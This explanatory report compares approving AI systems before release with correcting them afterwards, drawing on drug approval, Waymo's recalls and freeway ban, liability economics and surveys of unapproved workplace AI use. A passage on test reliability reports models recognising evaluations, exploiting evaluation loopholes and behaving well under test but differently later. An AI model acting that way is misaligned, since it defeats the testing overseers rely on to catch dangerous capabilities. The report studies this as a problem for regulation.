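# AI oversight when deployment moves faster than approval

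## What is the difference between approving AI systems in advance and correcting them afterwards?

Governments and companies oversee artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Under approval before release, which lawyers call ex ante oversight, nobody may release or use a system until someone with authority has allowed it. Under discovery and remediation, or ex post oversight, systems go into use first, and overseers then look for the harmful ones and repair, restrict or withdraw them. The United States regulates new medicines by the first method and new cars by the second, though the regulators of each also use parts of the other method.

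The speed of AI deployment complicates the choice between advance approval and later correction. A company can connect a general-purpose model to its customer records in an afternoon, and an employee can paste a contract into a chatbot without telling anyone. Both are deployments, meaning that someone has put an AI system to real use, whether among the public, inside a customer's organisation or inside the company that developed it. A rule requiring advance approval governs only the deployments that go through the approval process. The share that does is the rule's coverage, and when coverage is low, even a demanding test protects few people.

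### Approval before release

An approval system has five parts. The law has to define the product, so that developers know what needs permission, and specify which event triggers the requirement. The system also needs a test, a decision-maker who can refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without permission.

Drug regulation has all five. The product is a particular drug for a particular use, and the trigger is putting it on the market. For the test, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required companies to show safety and efficacy, generally in at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. The FDA decides, and a company that sells an unapproved drug risks prosecution and seizure of its stock.

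The hardest part of approving an AI system in advance is defining the product. A drug's molecule is the same five years after approval, but an AI developer updates its model, customers add their own instructions and tools, and the same model may tutor a child in one product and screen job applicants in another. Somebody has to decide whether the product is the model, a customer's version of it, or each use, and how much it may change before it needs approval again.

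Approval often misses safety problems, even when the product doesn't change. Downing and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2017 that about a third of the novel drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the strongest warning a US drug label can carry. The systematic review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* gives the same proportion and cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning or leaving the market over 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings in that older study came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

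Faster approval seems to leave more to correct afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved this way between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), a median of 2.2 years after approval, but only two left the market for safety reasons. The 69% is not directly comparable with rates for drugs in general, because cancer drugs tend to be toxic and this count includes any new entry under "warnings and precautions", a lower bar than a boxed warning.

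These figures count only the drugs that were approved, so they do not show that approval failed. They leave out every harm that the FDA prevented by refusing a drug or that a company avoided by abandoning one after a bad trial. Regulators also know that trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that, of 110 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one postmarketing requirement, a study that the company had to carry out after approval. Drug approval, the standard example of permission in advance, therefore also includes a large programme of studies afterwards.

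### Discovery and remediation

Correction afterwards also has five parts. The first is detection, which means noticing that a system is causing harm or nearly causing it. The second is triage, because there are many reports and only some of them point to a real defect. The other three are the power to act, a repair that works, and a way to learn from the case so that the next system does not repeat the problem.

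Since the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, car manufacturers in the United States have certified for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and can order a recall after a model goes on sale, but it does not approve models beforehand. European countries require type approval, meaning that a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. European authorities also recall defective cars, so they use both advance approval and later correction.

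A recall generally means withdrawing a system already in use, whether the provider is ordered to do so or chooses to. US car law uses the word more broadly, so a "recalled" car may simply receive a software update overnight.

When an AI system is corrected after deployment, the amount of damage it does first depends on detection time and repair time. Detection time runs from deployment to the discovery of a harm, and repair time runs from discovery to the harm's end. A later fix cannot undo a death or the publication of a secret. Such irreversible harm is the main reason to want approval first, though not the only one.

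### Waymo under both systems

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is subject to both an approval system and a correction system. California requires it to get permits, and NHTSA can make it recall its cars. Regulators used both systems in 2025 and 2026.

*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the approval rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, after Waymo already held a permit to deploy. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. Cars must cover 50,000 test miles in each phase and heavy trucks 500,000. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)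 has a separate approval process. CPUC (2026) dealt with Waymo's request for approval of an updated passenger safety plan, which the company needed because it was expanding into more of the state and introducing a new vehicle. Officials can easily see changes like these, but a change in the software's behaviour is much harder to see from outside.

The April rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions after granting a permit. The department can therefore use permits both to decide whether a company may operate and to restrict how it operates later.

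The school bus case went through the whole correction process and then had to start again, which shows that a repair needs its own test. In October 2025, media reports prompted NHTSA to investigate Waymo cars that drove around stopped school buses, according to its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated its software in November and notified NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Further incidents occurred in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, is now looking for the probable cause so that it can recommend ways to prevent similar cases. It names Waymo and the Austin school district as parties. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the repair had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo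 vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The freeway fault followed a similar course. On two days in April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and the company restricted freeway driving while it changed its operations. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an internal safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and the company's safety board decided on a recall on June 8. Waymo formally reported the recall on June 12, according to NHTSA (2026), before any car had received the remedy. It began installing new software on June 16, and by June 29,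 six weeks after the Bay Area incidents, every car capable of driverless operation had it.

That repair was not enough either. Waymo cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and did not need to take the permit away.

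California's order applied only within the state. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept carrying passengers on city streets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on November 19. One concerned cars that responded badly to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on November 6. The other concerned the closed freeway lanes and had no remedy. At the end of November, Rivers reported, Waymo was still working on one and was keeping its cars off freeways as a stopgap. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

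Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes across more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had, a figure that Sataua (2026) reports alongside the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The figure doesn't contradict the ban, because a fleet can be safer than people on average and still have a dangerous fault in one particular situation, which a test of the average may miss. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so miles driven by last year's version are uncertain evidence about this year's. The same problem weakens any approval based on past testing.

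The Waymo case makes correction after deployment look easier than it would be for some other AI systems. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so there were warnings to act on before anyone was hurt. Waymo is also a central operator, a company that can change or stop many deployments from one place. Because it owns all of its cars, it had no other owners to notify and no customers to persuade. Oversight of a downloaded model running on machines its developer cannot reach would have neither advantage.

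### How the question reached frontier AI

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to both approaches. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. Approving an AI system in advance therefore means judging it before its effects are known, while waiting to correct it provides more evidence but makes changes harder. Legal scholars later used the term "pacing problem" for the related observation that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it.

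For the most capable AI, the argument took its present shape in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identified three problems with frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Its contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. The first problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so even the developer may not know what a new model can do. The second is that the developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. The third is that capabilities can spread quickly to others, who may then avoid the original safeguards.

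Approval in advance can fail because a test can miss a capability that nobody thought to look for. Correction afterwards can also fail, because misuse is hard to stop and a model that has spread is hard to recall.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposes elements of both advance approval and later correction. It calls for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. One option for securing compliance is to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and potentially one to develop it. Another is a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish violations. Under the paper's initial list of standards, developers would assess a model's risks and have outside experts examine it before release. If significant new information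 about its capabilities came to light after release, they would repeat the assessment and update the safeguards. The paper raises concerns that regulation could move too slowly to keep up with the technology, or could stifle it.

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued for licensing AI in advance. Liability and similar rules apply only after harm has occurred, and he argued that some harms from advanced AI might be too severe to wait for. He acknowledged that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy and that even leading developers discovered safety problems after deployment. He therefore wanted licences to include monitoring of models in use. He also suggested that speed might be a regulator's most important attribute. This is a demanding requirement for a licensing system, because developers must wait for approval before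 they can proceed.

### Three layers of deployment

Smith divided the making of a frontier system into acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it, and thought regulators could require a licence at each stage. Judging whether deployment outruns approval requires dividing the deployment stage further, because AI systems go into use at three layers, with very different numbers of systems at each.

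The first layer is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own model for real work before releasing it, or instead of releasing it. For example, engineers might have an unreleased model write the company's code. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover this use. Smith made a similar point about training, arguing that a thief could steal a powerful model from a poorly secured computing cluster before any deployment licence applied. To cover internal deployment, a regulator would need a rule that takes effect earlier.

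Release is the second layer. The developer may offer a closed model, which users reach only through servers controlled by the developer or a host, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of computation as an initial way to identify the models that matter. A competent agency could plausibly examine every frontier release.

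Organisations in every sector build products on released models, which developers offer through chatbots, downloads and programming interfaces. Some of these products are safety-critical, and nobody has a complete list of them all. Suppose that six developers release 30 frontier models in a year, and that 10,000 organisations each build five applications on them. A regulator able to review 130 cases a year could cover all 30 models but only 100 of the 50,000 applications, or one in 500. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic numbers the regulator would still be unable to review every application.

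Approval can keep pace with the release of AI models but not with the deployment of systems built on them, even in the same country and year. If a hospital uses an approved model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, no one may have examined that use, and the model's approval is little evidence that it ranks patients safely. Laws now in force impose duties at different layers, such as the model or its use, which is one reason why people who disagree about whether AI regulation can keep up are often talking about different things.

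Approving or correcting a model also affects the organisations that build on it. If a regulator keeps a model with a dangerous capability off the market, no downstream organisation can use it. If a developer repairs a closed model, the repair reaches every customer who uses that version. Keeping an open-weight model off the market has the same effect as for a closed one, but after release the developer can only publish a corrected version and cannot make anyone install it.

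## When is approval the better tool, and when is later correction?

A regulator that can examine every frontier model, but only a small fraction of the products companies build on them, has to decide where advance review is worthwhile. Economists studied a similar choice decades ago for factories, drugs and fire safety. They asked when the law should require precautions in advance, and when it should let people act and make them pay for any harm.

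### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared safety regulation with liability, the legal duty to compensate the people one harms. He argued that the better tool depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

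Firms usually understand their own activities better than officials do, which favours liability. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. An authority that doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on it can't set a sensible penalty for leaving it there, but it can charge for an injury. When the authority knows more than the firm, acting before harm occurs works better. If officials have evidence that an insecticide causes cancer and the people spraying it have none, the threat of a lawsuit won't change what those people do, but a ban will and a warning might.

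Knowledge about an AI system's risks is scattered. The developer has its test results, a hospital knows its own patients, and a regulator with reports from forty hospitals may know more than either. Sometimes nobody knows about a danger, since dangerous capabilities can surprise even the developer, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. That weakens liability as well as approval, because a firm can't take precautions against a danger nobody has thought of.

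Regulation has an advantage when the possible harm exceeds what the injurer can pay. In Shavell's example, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would want to prevent the act. A penalty that applies only after harm deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. A guaranteed fine of 100 for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. Economists call an injurer who can't pay in full "judgment-proof". A small start-up could be judgment-proof after one bad product, and even the largest AI company would be after a catastrophe.

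Liability also fails if nobody sues. The victim of a car crash usually knows who hit them, but in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell pointed to health and environmental harms that are hard to trace to a source or are spread across many people who each suffer only a little. Many AI harms are similar. A job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly rejects may never learn that software made the decision.

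Liability often costs less to administer than approval. Most dangerous behaviour harms nobody, so a system that acts only after harm occurs handles far fewer cases. Shavell (2003) conjectured that courts would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they had to judge risky acts as well as accidents. But each liability case is expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

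Safety regulators keep their costs down by checking things that are easy to check. They make a hotel install sprinklers, but they don't normally police how much wood it stores in the basement. An AI regulator with a small staff would face the same pressure. It could easily confirm that a company keeps logs and has written a risk assessment, but might never find out how the system treats its users.

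Shavell's four factors favour advance rules for rare disasters that no company could pay for, and later remedies for common injuries that victims can trace. But later correction includes recalls as well as liability. A damages award compensates a victim and warns other firms, whereas a recall stops the harm. A recall can work even when the company is bankrupt, as long as somebody can still switch the product off. Its success depends much more on how quickly people find and fix the fault than on whether the company can pay, and Shavell's factors don't include time.

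### Why the law often uses both

Shavell also worked out when a government should combine the two tools. In his 1983 model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident of size H happens with probability π(x), which falls as x rises. Society wants the firm to minimise x + π(x)H. A firm that faces only liability minimises

x + π(x) · q · min(H, y)

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is everything the firm owns. If q is below 1 or y is below H, the firm takes too little care. A regulator has a different difficulty. It knows how H varies across the industry but can't tell which firm is which, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little.

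Using both tools reduces both errors. The regulator can lower its standard, which eases the burden on the safest firms, and rely on liability to push more dangerous firms above the minimum. Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that using both is generally better for society than using either alone. But liability adds nothing if it is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires, and regulation is unnecessary if every victim sues and every firm can pay.

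Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found that the tools can complement each other, but for a different reason. They studied negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. The firm has to choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will require.

The working paper that came before the article, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), explains the firm's reasoning. Extra care lowers the expected damage and improves the odds that the court will find the firm careful enough. If the firm is very unsure how much care the court will require, a little more care barely changes those odds, and the firm has a fair chance of escaping liability anyway, so it takes too little care. If it is only slightly unsure, it takes too much, to be safe. A minimum standard always raises care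 in this model, so it helps where firms take too little and makes things worse where they already take too much. Where it helps, the regulator should set it lower than it would if there were no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, completed the argument by adding one mild assumption.

The working paper cites genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty about the legal standard. AI fits at least as well, because courts have had little time to decide what a careful developer does. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a minimum standard. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* deals with accidents whose potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. When victims can be only partly compensated, as after a death or serious injury, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy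 may combine it with regulation.

These results carry over to AI with the large reservation that both models assume complete coverage, which is the assumption most in doubt for AI. In Shavell's model, a firm must meet the standard before it can operate, and Kolstad and colleagues assume that enforcement is certain.

### What makes approval work for drugs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what drug approval depends on and whether frontier AI offers the same conditions. Under approval regulation, as the paper defines it, a firm must run tests, and the regulator can veto further progress based on the results. The veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they will soon need another approval, which gives them a reason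 to behave well during the current one.

A drug regulator has a specific molecule to examine and can easily find the company responsible. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how often it happens. Companies have to register a drug with the FDA before testing it in people, so regulators know about the testing. Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies all make it difficult to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale.

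Frontier AI is a poor match for approval, partly because the product is hard to define. Customers can fine-tune a model by training it further on new examples, and each modified version may carry different risks. These differences also weaken the evidence about safety. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If a thousand companies each run their own variant of a model, an accident with one may be poor evidence about the rest.

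The harms of frontier AI are also more uncertain than those of a drug. Researchers mostly know a drug's possible harms and need to find out how likely each one is. With frontier AI, they have neither a complete list of harms nor the probabilities. Developers rely on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it fail, but they tend to try attacks they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, none of which included a severe enough fall in house prices.

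AI harms can spread in ways that a drug's side effects don't. A drug that fails in trials goes unused and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an unreleased AI model is still dangerous if it is stolen, as Smith warned. A country with strict rules is also exposed to models from countries with lax ones, so international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines.

Regulators would also struggle to see what developers are doing. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nobody watches AI developers on anything like that scale. But large training runs need data centres full of chips, so the companies that supply the computing power might notice an unreported run. Even drug regulators have trouble making companies finish their tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled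 only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They point out that American drug regulation began with later correction. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but not veto new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. AI regulators might learn from reporting rules and accidents in the same way. The weakness of this plan, they acknowledge, is that regulators may learn too late, because the worst accidents may be hard to recover from.

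### The case for licensing

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue that later correction can fail because companies have far more money and expertise than the authorities that supervise them, lawsuits take years, and a profitable firm can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. They would presume a high-risk system unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They would also keep lawsuits and audits.

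This partly solves the problem of who knows the risk. Officials no longer have to discover what the firm knows, because the firm must produce the evidence or stay off the market. Carpenter and Ezell object that a firm can't produce evidence nobody knows how to collect, but that objection is weaker for the systems Malgieri and Pasquale have in mind. They take their definition of high risk from the draft of the European Union's AI Act, whose list includes systems for hiring, education, policing and access to public services. Many of the harms from these systems are familiar and measurable. A regulator can check whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, much as it can check a drug for liver damage. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval can yet handle catastrophic risks from frontier models,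 while Malgieri and Pasquale want it for particular uses of AI whose harms people already understand.

Malgieri and Pasquale also describe how acting late can hurt users. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, when both already had many users. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but note that many users had come to depend on the products and were distressed to lose them. By then, people would be hurt whether the products were banned or left alone, a choice that a refusal before release would have avoided.

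Malgieri and Pasquale would keep the number of licences manageable by starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. A provider might, for example, have to demonstrate fairness and accuracy once its system affects more than a million people. Such a threshold could let a regulator cover much of the use of AI while reviewing only a small share of deployments. If 100 applications out of 50,000 account for half of all use, reviewing those 100 covers half of the use. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, as Malgieri and Pasquale concede, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm with few customers.

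### A rough calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows how much coverage and speed matter. Take one harmful deployment that does I units of irreversible harm at the start and then h units a day for a lifetime of T days. Without oversight it does I + hT units of harm. Let c be the coverage of an approval system and p its catch rate, the share of harmful systems under review that it stops. On average, approval alone prevents

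cp(I + hT).

Now suppose that overseers rely on discovery instead. They find and repair a share d of harmful deployments, taking D days to detect the harm and R days to repair the system. They can't prevent the initial harm or anything that happens before the repair, so discovery alone prevents

dh(T − D − R).

Suppose approval covers half of deployments and catches 80% of the harmful ones it reviews. Later correction finds 80% of all harmful deployments, and detection and repair together take 60 days. Each harmful deployment does one unit of harm a day for a year. Later correction then prevents an average of 0.8 × 305 = 244 units per harmful deployment, while approval prevents 0.4 × 365 = 146 if none of the harm is irreversible. Later correction therefore prevents much more of the harm that builds up steadily, even though it prevents none in the first 60 days.

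Irreversible harm changes the result. Approval matches later correction when I reaches 245, meaning that the deployment does as much damage at the start as it would over the next eight months. If coverage falls to 0.1, the break-even point rises to 2,685, or more than seven years of daily harm. The table gives the break-even value of I for other combinations, under the same assumptions about discovery.

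| Coverage (c) | Catch rate 0.8 | Catch rate 0.5 | Catch rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Approval is ahead even at I = 0 | 123 | 855 |
| 0.5 | 245 | 611 | 2,075 |
| 0.1 | 2,685 | 4,515 | 11,835 |

These inputs are invented, and real coverage inside organisations and repair times vary widely. The result also depends on whether repairs work. If half of them failed, as Waymo's first freeway fix did, discovery would prevent only 122 units of harm, and approval with 50% coverage would be better even without irreversible harm. Withdrawal can also hurt users, as it did in Italy. If each withdrawal caused them 50 units of harm, discovery would prevent a net 204 units and the break-even point would fall from 245 to 145.

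Governments don't have to choose one tool. With both, discovery gets a chance at whatever approval misses, and together they prevent

cp(I + hT) + (1 − cp)dh(T − D − R).

With the original numbers and no irreversible harm, that comes to 292 of the 365 units. Approval adds only 48 units to what discovery would have prevented anyway, and about 10 at 10% coverage. Discovery prevents no irreversible harm, so it doesn't reduce what approval contributes there. If a good correction system already exists, the main reason to add approval is therefore to prevent irreversible harm.

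Approval also delays harmless systems. Suppose 99 of every 100 deployments are harmless, each is worth 0.1 units a day to its users, and a review takes 30 days. If every deployment is reviewed, the delay loses users 99 × 0.1 × 30 = 297 units for every harmful deployment. Adding approval to discovery gains 0.8 × (I + 121), so it is worthwhile only if I is above about 250. Reviewing fewer deployments doesn't change that threshold if harmless and harmful ones skip review at the same rate, because the losses and gains shrink in proportion. The threshold rises if careful companies apply for approval more often than reckless ones. If half of the harmless deployments go through review but only a tenth of the harmful ones do, I has to exceed 1,735.

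Approval may also encourage some useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. A firm that meets a standard set in advance could receive lighter penalties or sometimes full protection from liability. A hospital worried about lawsuits might adopt an approved diagnostic tool sooner than an unapproved one, which would offset part of the delay caused by approval.

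### Many products on one model

The calculation treats each deployment as independent, which is often wrong for AI. If a regulator reviews 1,000 harmful products with unrelated faults and has an 80% chance of catching each one, it will stop about 800. But if all 1,000 inherit the same fault from one model, and the regulator tests that model with an 80% chance of finding the fault, it will stop either all of them or none. The average is still 800, but there is a one-in-five chance that the regulator stops none. Testing each product separately wouldn't help much if every test tended to miss the same fault.

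Shared models can also make oversight nearly complete at the model layer and speed up detection. If a faulty product has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of causing an incident that somebody recognises, it will run for 1,000 days on average before anyone notices. A thousand products with the same fault will usually produce an incident within a day or two. A central operator could then repair all of them together, provided that whoever sees the incident reports it and somebody traces it to the model.

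The formula for discovery also assumes that the harm stops when overseers withdraw the system. If thieves have already copied the model, or it has already helped someone build a weapon, withdrawal comes too late. Such harm belongs in I even if the victims suffer it months later. For such harms, fast detection is of little use unless overseers find the problem before the copying or misuse.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

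Nobody knows the true catch rate, p, for frontier AI. Uncertainty alone is no reason to give up on approval, because an even chance that p is 0.6 or 1.0 gives the same average result as knowing that p is 0.8. Overconfidence is more dangerous than uncertainty. If a regulator believes its tests catch 80% of harmful systems but they catch only 20%, the break-even point at half coverage is 2,075, not 245.

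Recent evidence suggests that overconfidence is a risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder, as models more often distinguished between a test and real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) had similarly noted that training might encourage advanced models to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

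A larger drug trial gives a better estimate of a drug's danger, because a chemical that damages the liver will do so whether or not anyone is running a trial. An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and a larger test may only give it more chances to notice. Prediction is harder still because models' abilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so a regulator can't assume that a model that passes a hard test will handle an easier job safely.

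Even an inconclusive test can be useful if developers respond to it cautiously. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several AI companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. A regulator could likewise require safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a severe harm. This rule would catch more dangerous systems than one requiring proof of danger, but it would also burden more harmless ones. It makes most sense where the possible harm is irreversible.

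## What does shadow IT show about rules that require permission?

The coverage figures in the calculation above were invented, but workplaces offer some real evidence. Employers have long required staff to get software approved before using it, but staff have long used software without asking. Specialists use the term shadow IT for software that people use for work without the approval or knowledge of those responsible for it, and shadow AI when that software is an AI tool.

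### Why staff don't ask

Staff who turn to shadow IT usually need something the IT department hasn't provided. *Shadow IT Systems* (Fürstenau and Rothe, 2014) describes a project coordinator who has to present to the board at short notice and needs a way to keep track of the project. Excel is cheap, widely available and quick to use, while the IT department may take a long time to decide. Sometimes the department can't build what a business unit wants, or the unit believes it can't. Online services make it even easier to go around the department, because a unit can subscribe to one itself.

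If a tool would save an employee two hours a week and approval takes six months, the employee loses 52 hours by waiting for permission. The risks of not asking, such as a data leak, fall mostly on the employer, and the employee may never get caught. Fürstenau and Rothe note that IT departments often don't know how much shadow IT their organisation has. The people who build it have reasons to keep quiet, since they have spent their own unit's money on it, may feel attached to it and don't want to give up control.

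The same pressures apply to AI, even in organisations that take security seriously. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, all of which operate critical infrastructure under strict security laws. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. Staff used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise documents and make sense of regulations.

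These organisations approved tools far more slowly than new ones appeared. One interviewee worked with five-year planning cycles, and another said that a four-year regulatory cycle could make a company miss any investment it hadn't foreseen. Staff already had chatbots on their phones. Many employers eventually bought an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, but some staff kept using public chatbots, particularly where they found the approved tool less capable.

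Approval can also go out of date without any employee breaking a rule. Several interviewees complained that suppliers had switched on AI features in software that the organisation had approved before those features existed. Such software still counts as approved, although nobody has assessed what it now does with the organisation's data.

### How common is it?

The largest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The questions about work went to more than 32,000 employees, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of these employees, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. *Detecting Shadow AI*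 (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites both figures as evidence that shadow AI is widespread and well hidden.

Neither percentage measures the use of unapproved tools. Employees may break a policy by putting customer data into an approved chatbot, and they can use any chatbot without breaking a policy if their employer doesn't have one. Only two in five employees said that their organisation had a policy on generative AI, so some of those who admitted a breach were probably thinking of broader rules, such as those on confidential information. Hiding AI use doesn't show that the tool was unapproved either, because an employee may pass off an approved tool's writing as their own.

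The result also depends on who answers and how researchers combine the questions. In the Melbourne study, 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. If only these regular users answered the question about breaking policy, the 44% would be about a quarter of all employees. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports from the same study that 57% were not transparent about their use or avoided revealing it, a slightly different measure from the one behind the 61%.

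Two surveys reported in 2026 came closer to measuring unapproved use, but their results were quite different. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations and found that between one-fifth and one-third used AI outside the IT department's influence and governance, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 people at British and American firms with more than 500 employees and found that 49% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*.

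Different definitions could explain much of the gap. Someone who normally uses the company's assistant but sometimes turns to a free chatbot belongs in BlackFog's 49%. Lenovo divided workers into those with tools and training from IT and those using consumer services on their own, so it might put the same person in the first group.

BlackFog's respondents also seem to have used AI more. About 86% used it for work at least weekly, while 58% of those in the Melbourne study used it regularly. If unapproved use is equally common among AI users in both groups, BlackFog's 49% would fall to about 33% in a workforce like Melbourne's. This adjustment is rough, because "regular" and "weekly" don't mean the same thing and the Melbourne survey covered many more countries.

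All three sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. BlackFog sells products that stop data from leaving a company, Lenovo sells computers and IT services, and KPMG advises companies on AI. A company that sells protection from shadow AI has a reason to define it broadly and publicise the largest number. The Melbourne study is the best protected against this bias because the university team designed and analysed it independently. But employees also have a reason to understate their rule-breaking, even in an anonymous survey, so the true figures could be higher than the published ones.

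Probably between a fifth and a half of employees at large organisations use AI at work without approval. Coverage, the share of deployments that are approved, also depends on how many tools each person uses. Suppose 100 employees each use one approved assistant, and 49 of them also use two unapproved tools each. That makes 100 approved deployments and 98 unapproved ones, so coverage is 51%. If those 49 people use four unapproved tools each, coverage falls to 34%, but a survey would still find that 49% of employees use unapproved tools.

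Counting unapproved tools may also miss riskier behaviour. In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval, slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools. If people answered consistently, at least some of them had connected an approved tool to a system it had no permission to access.

### What bans do

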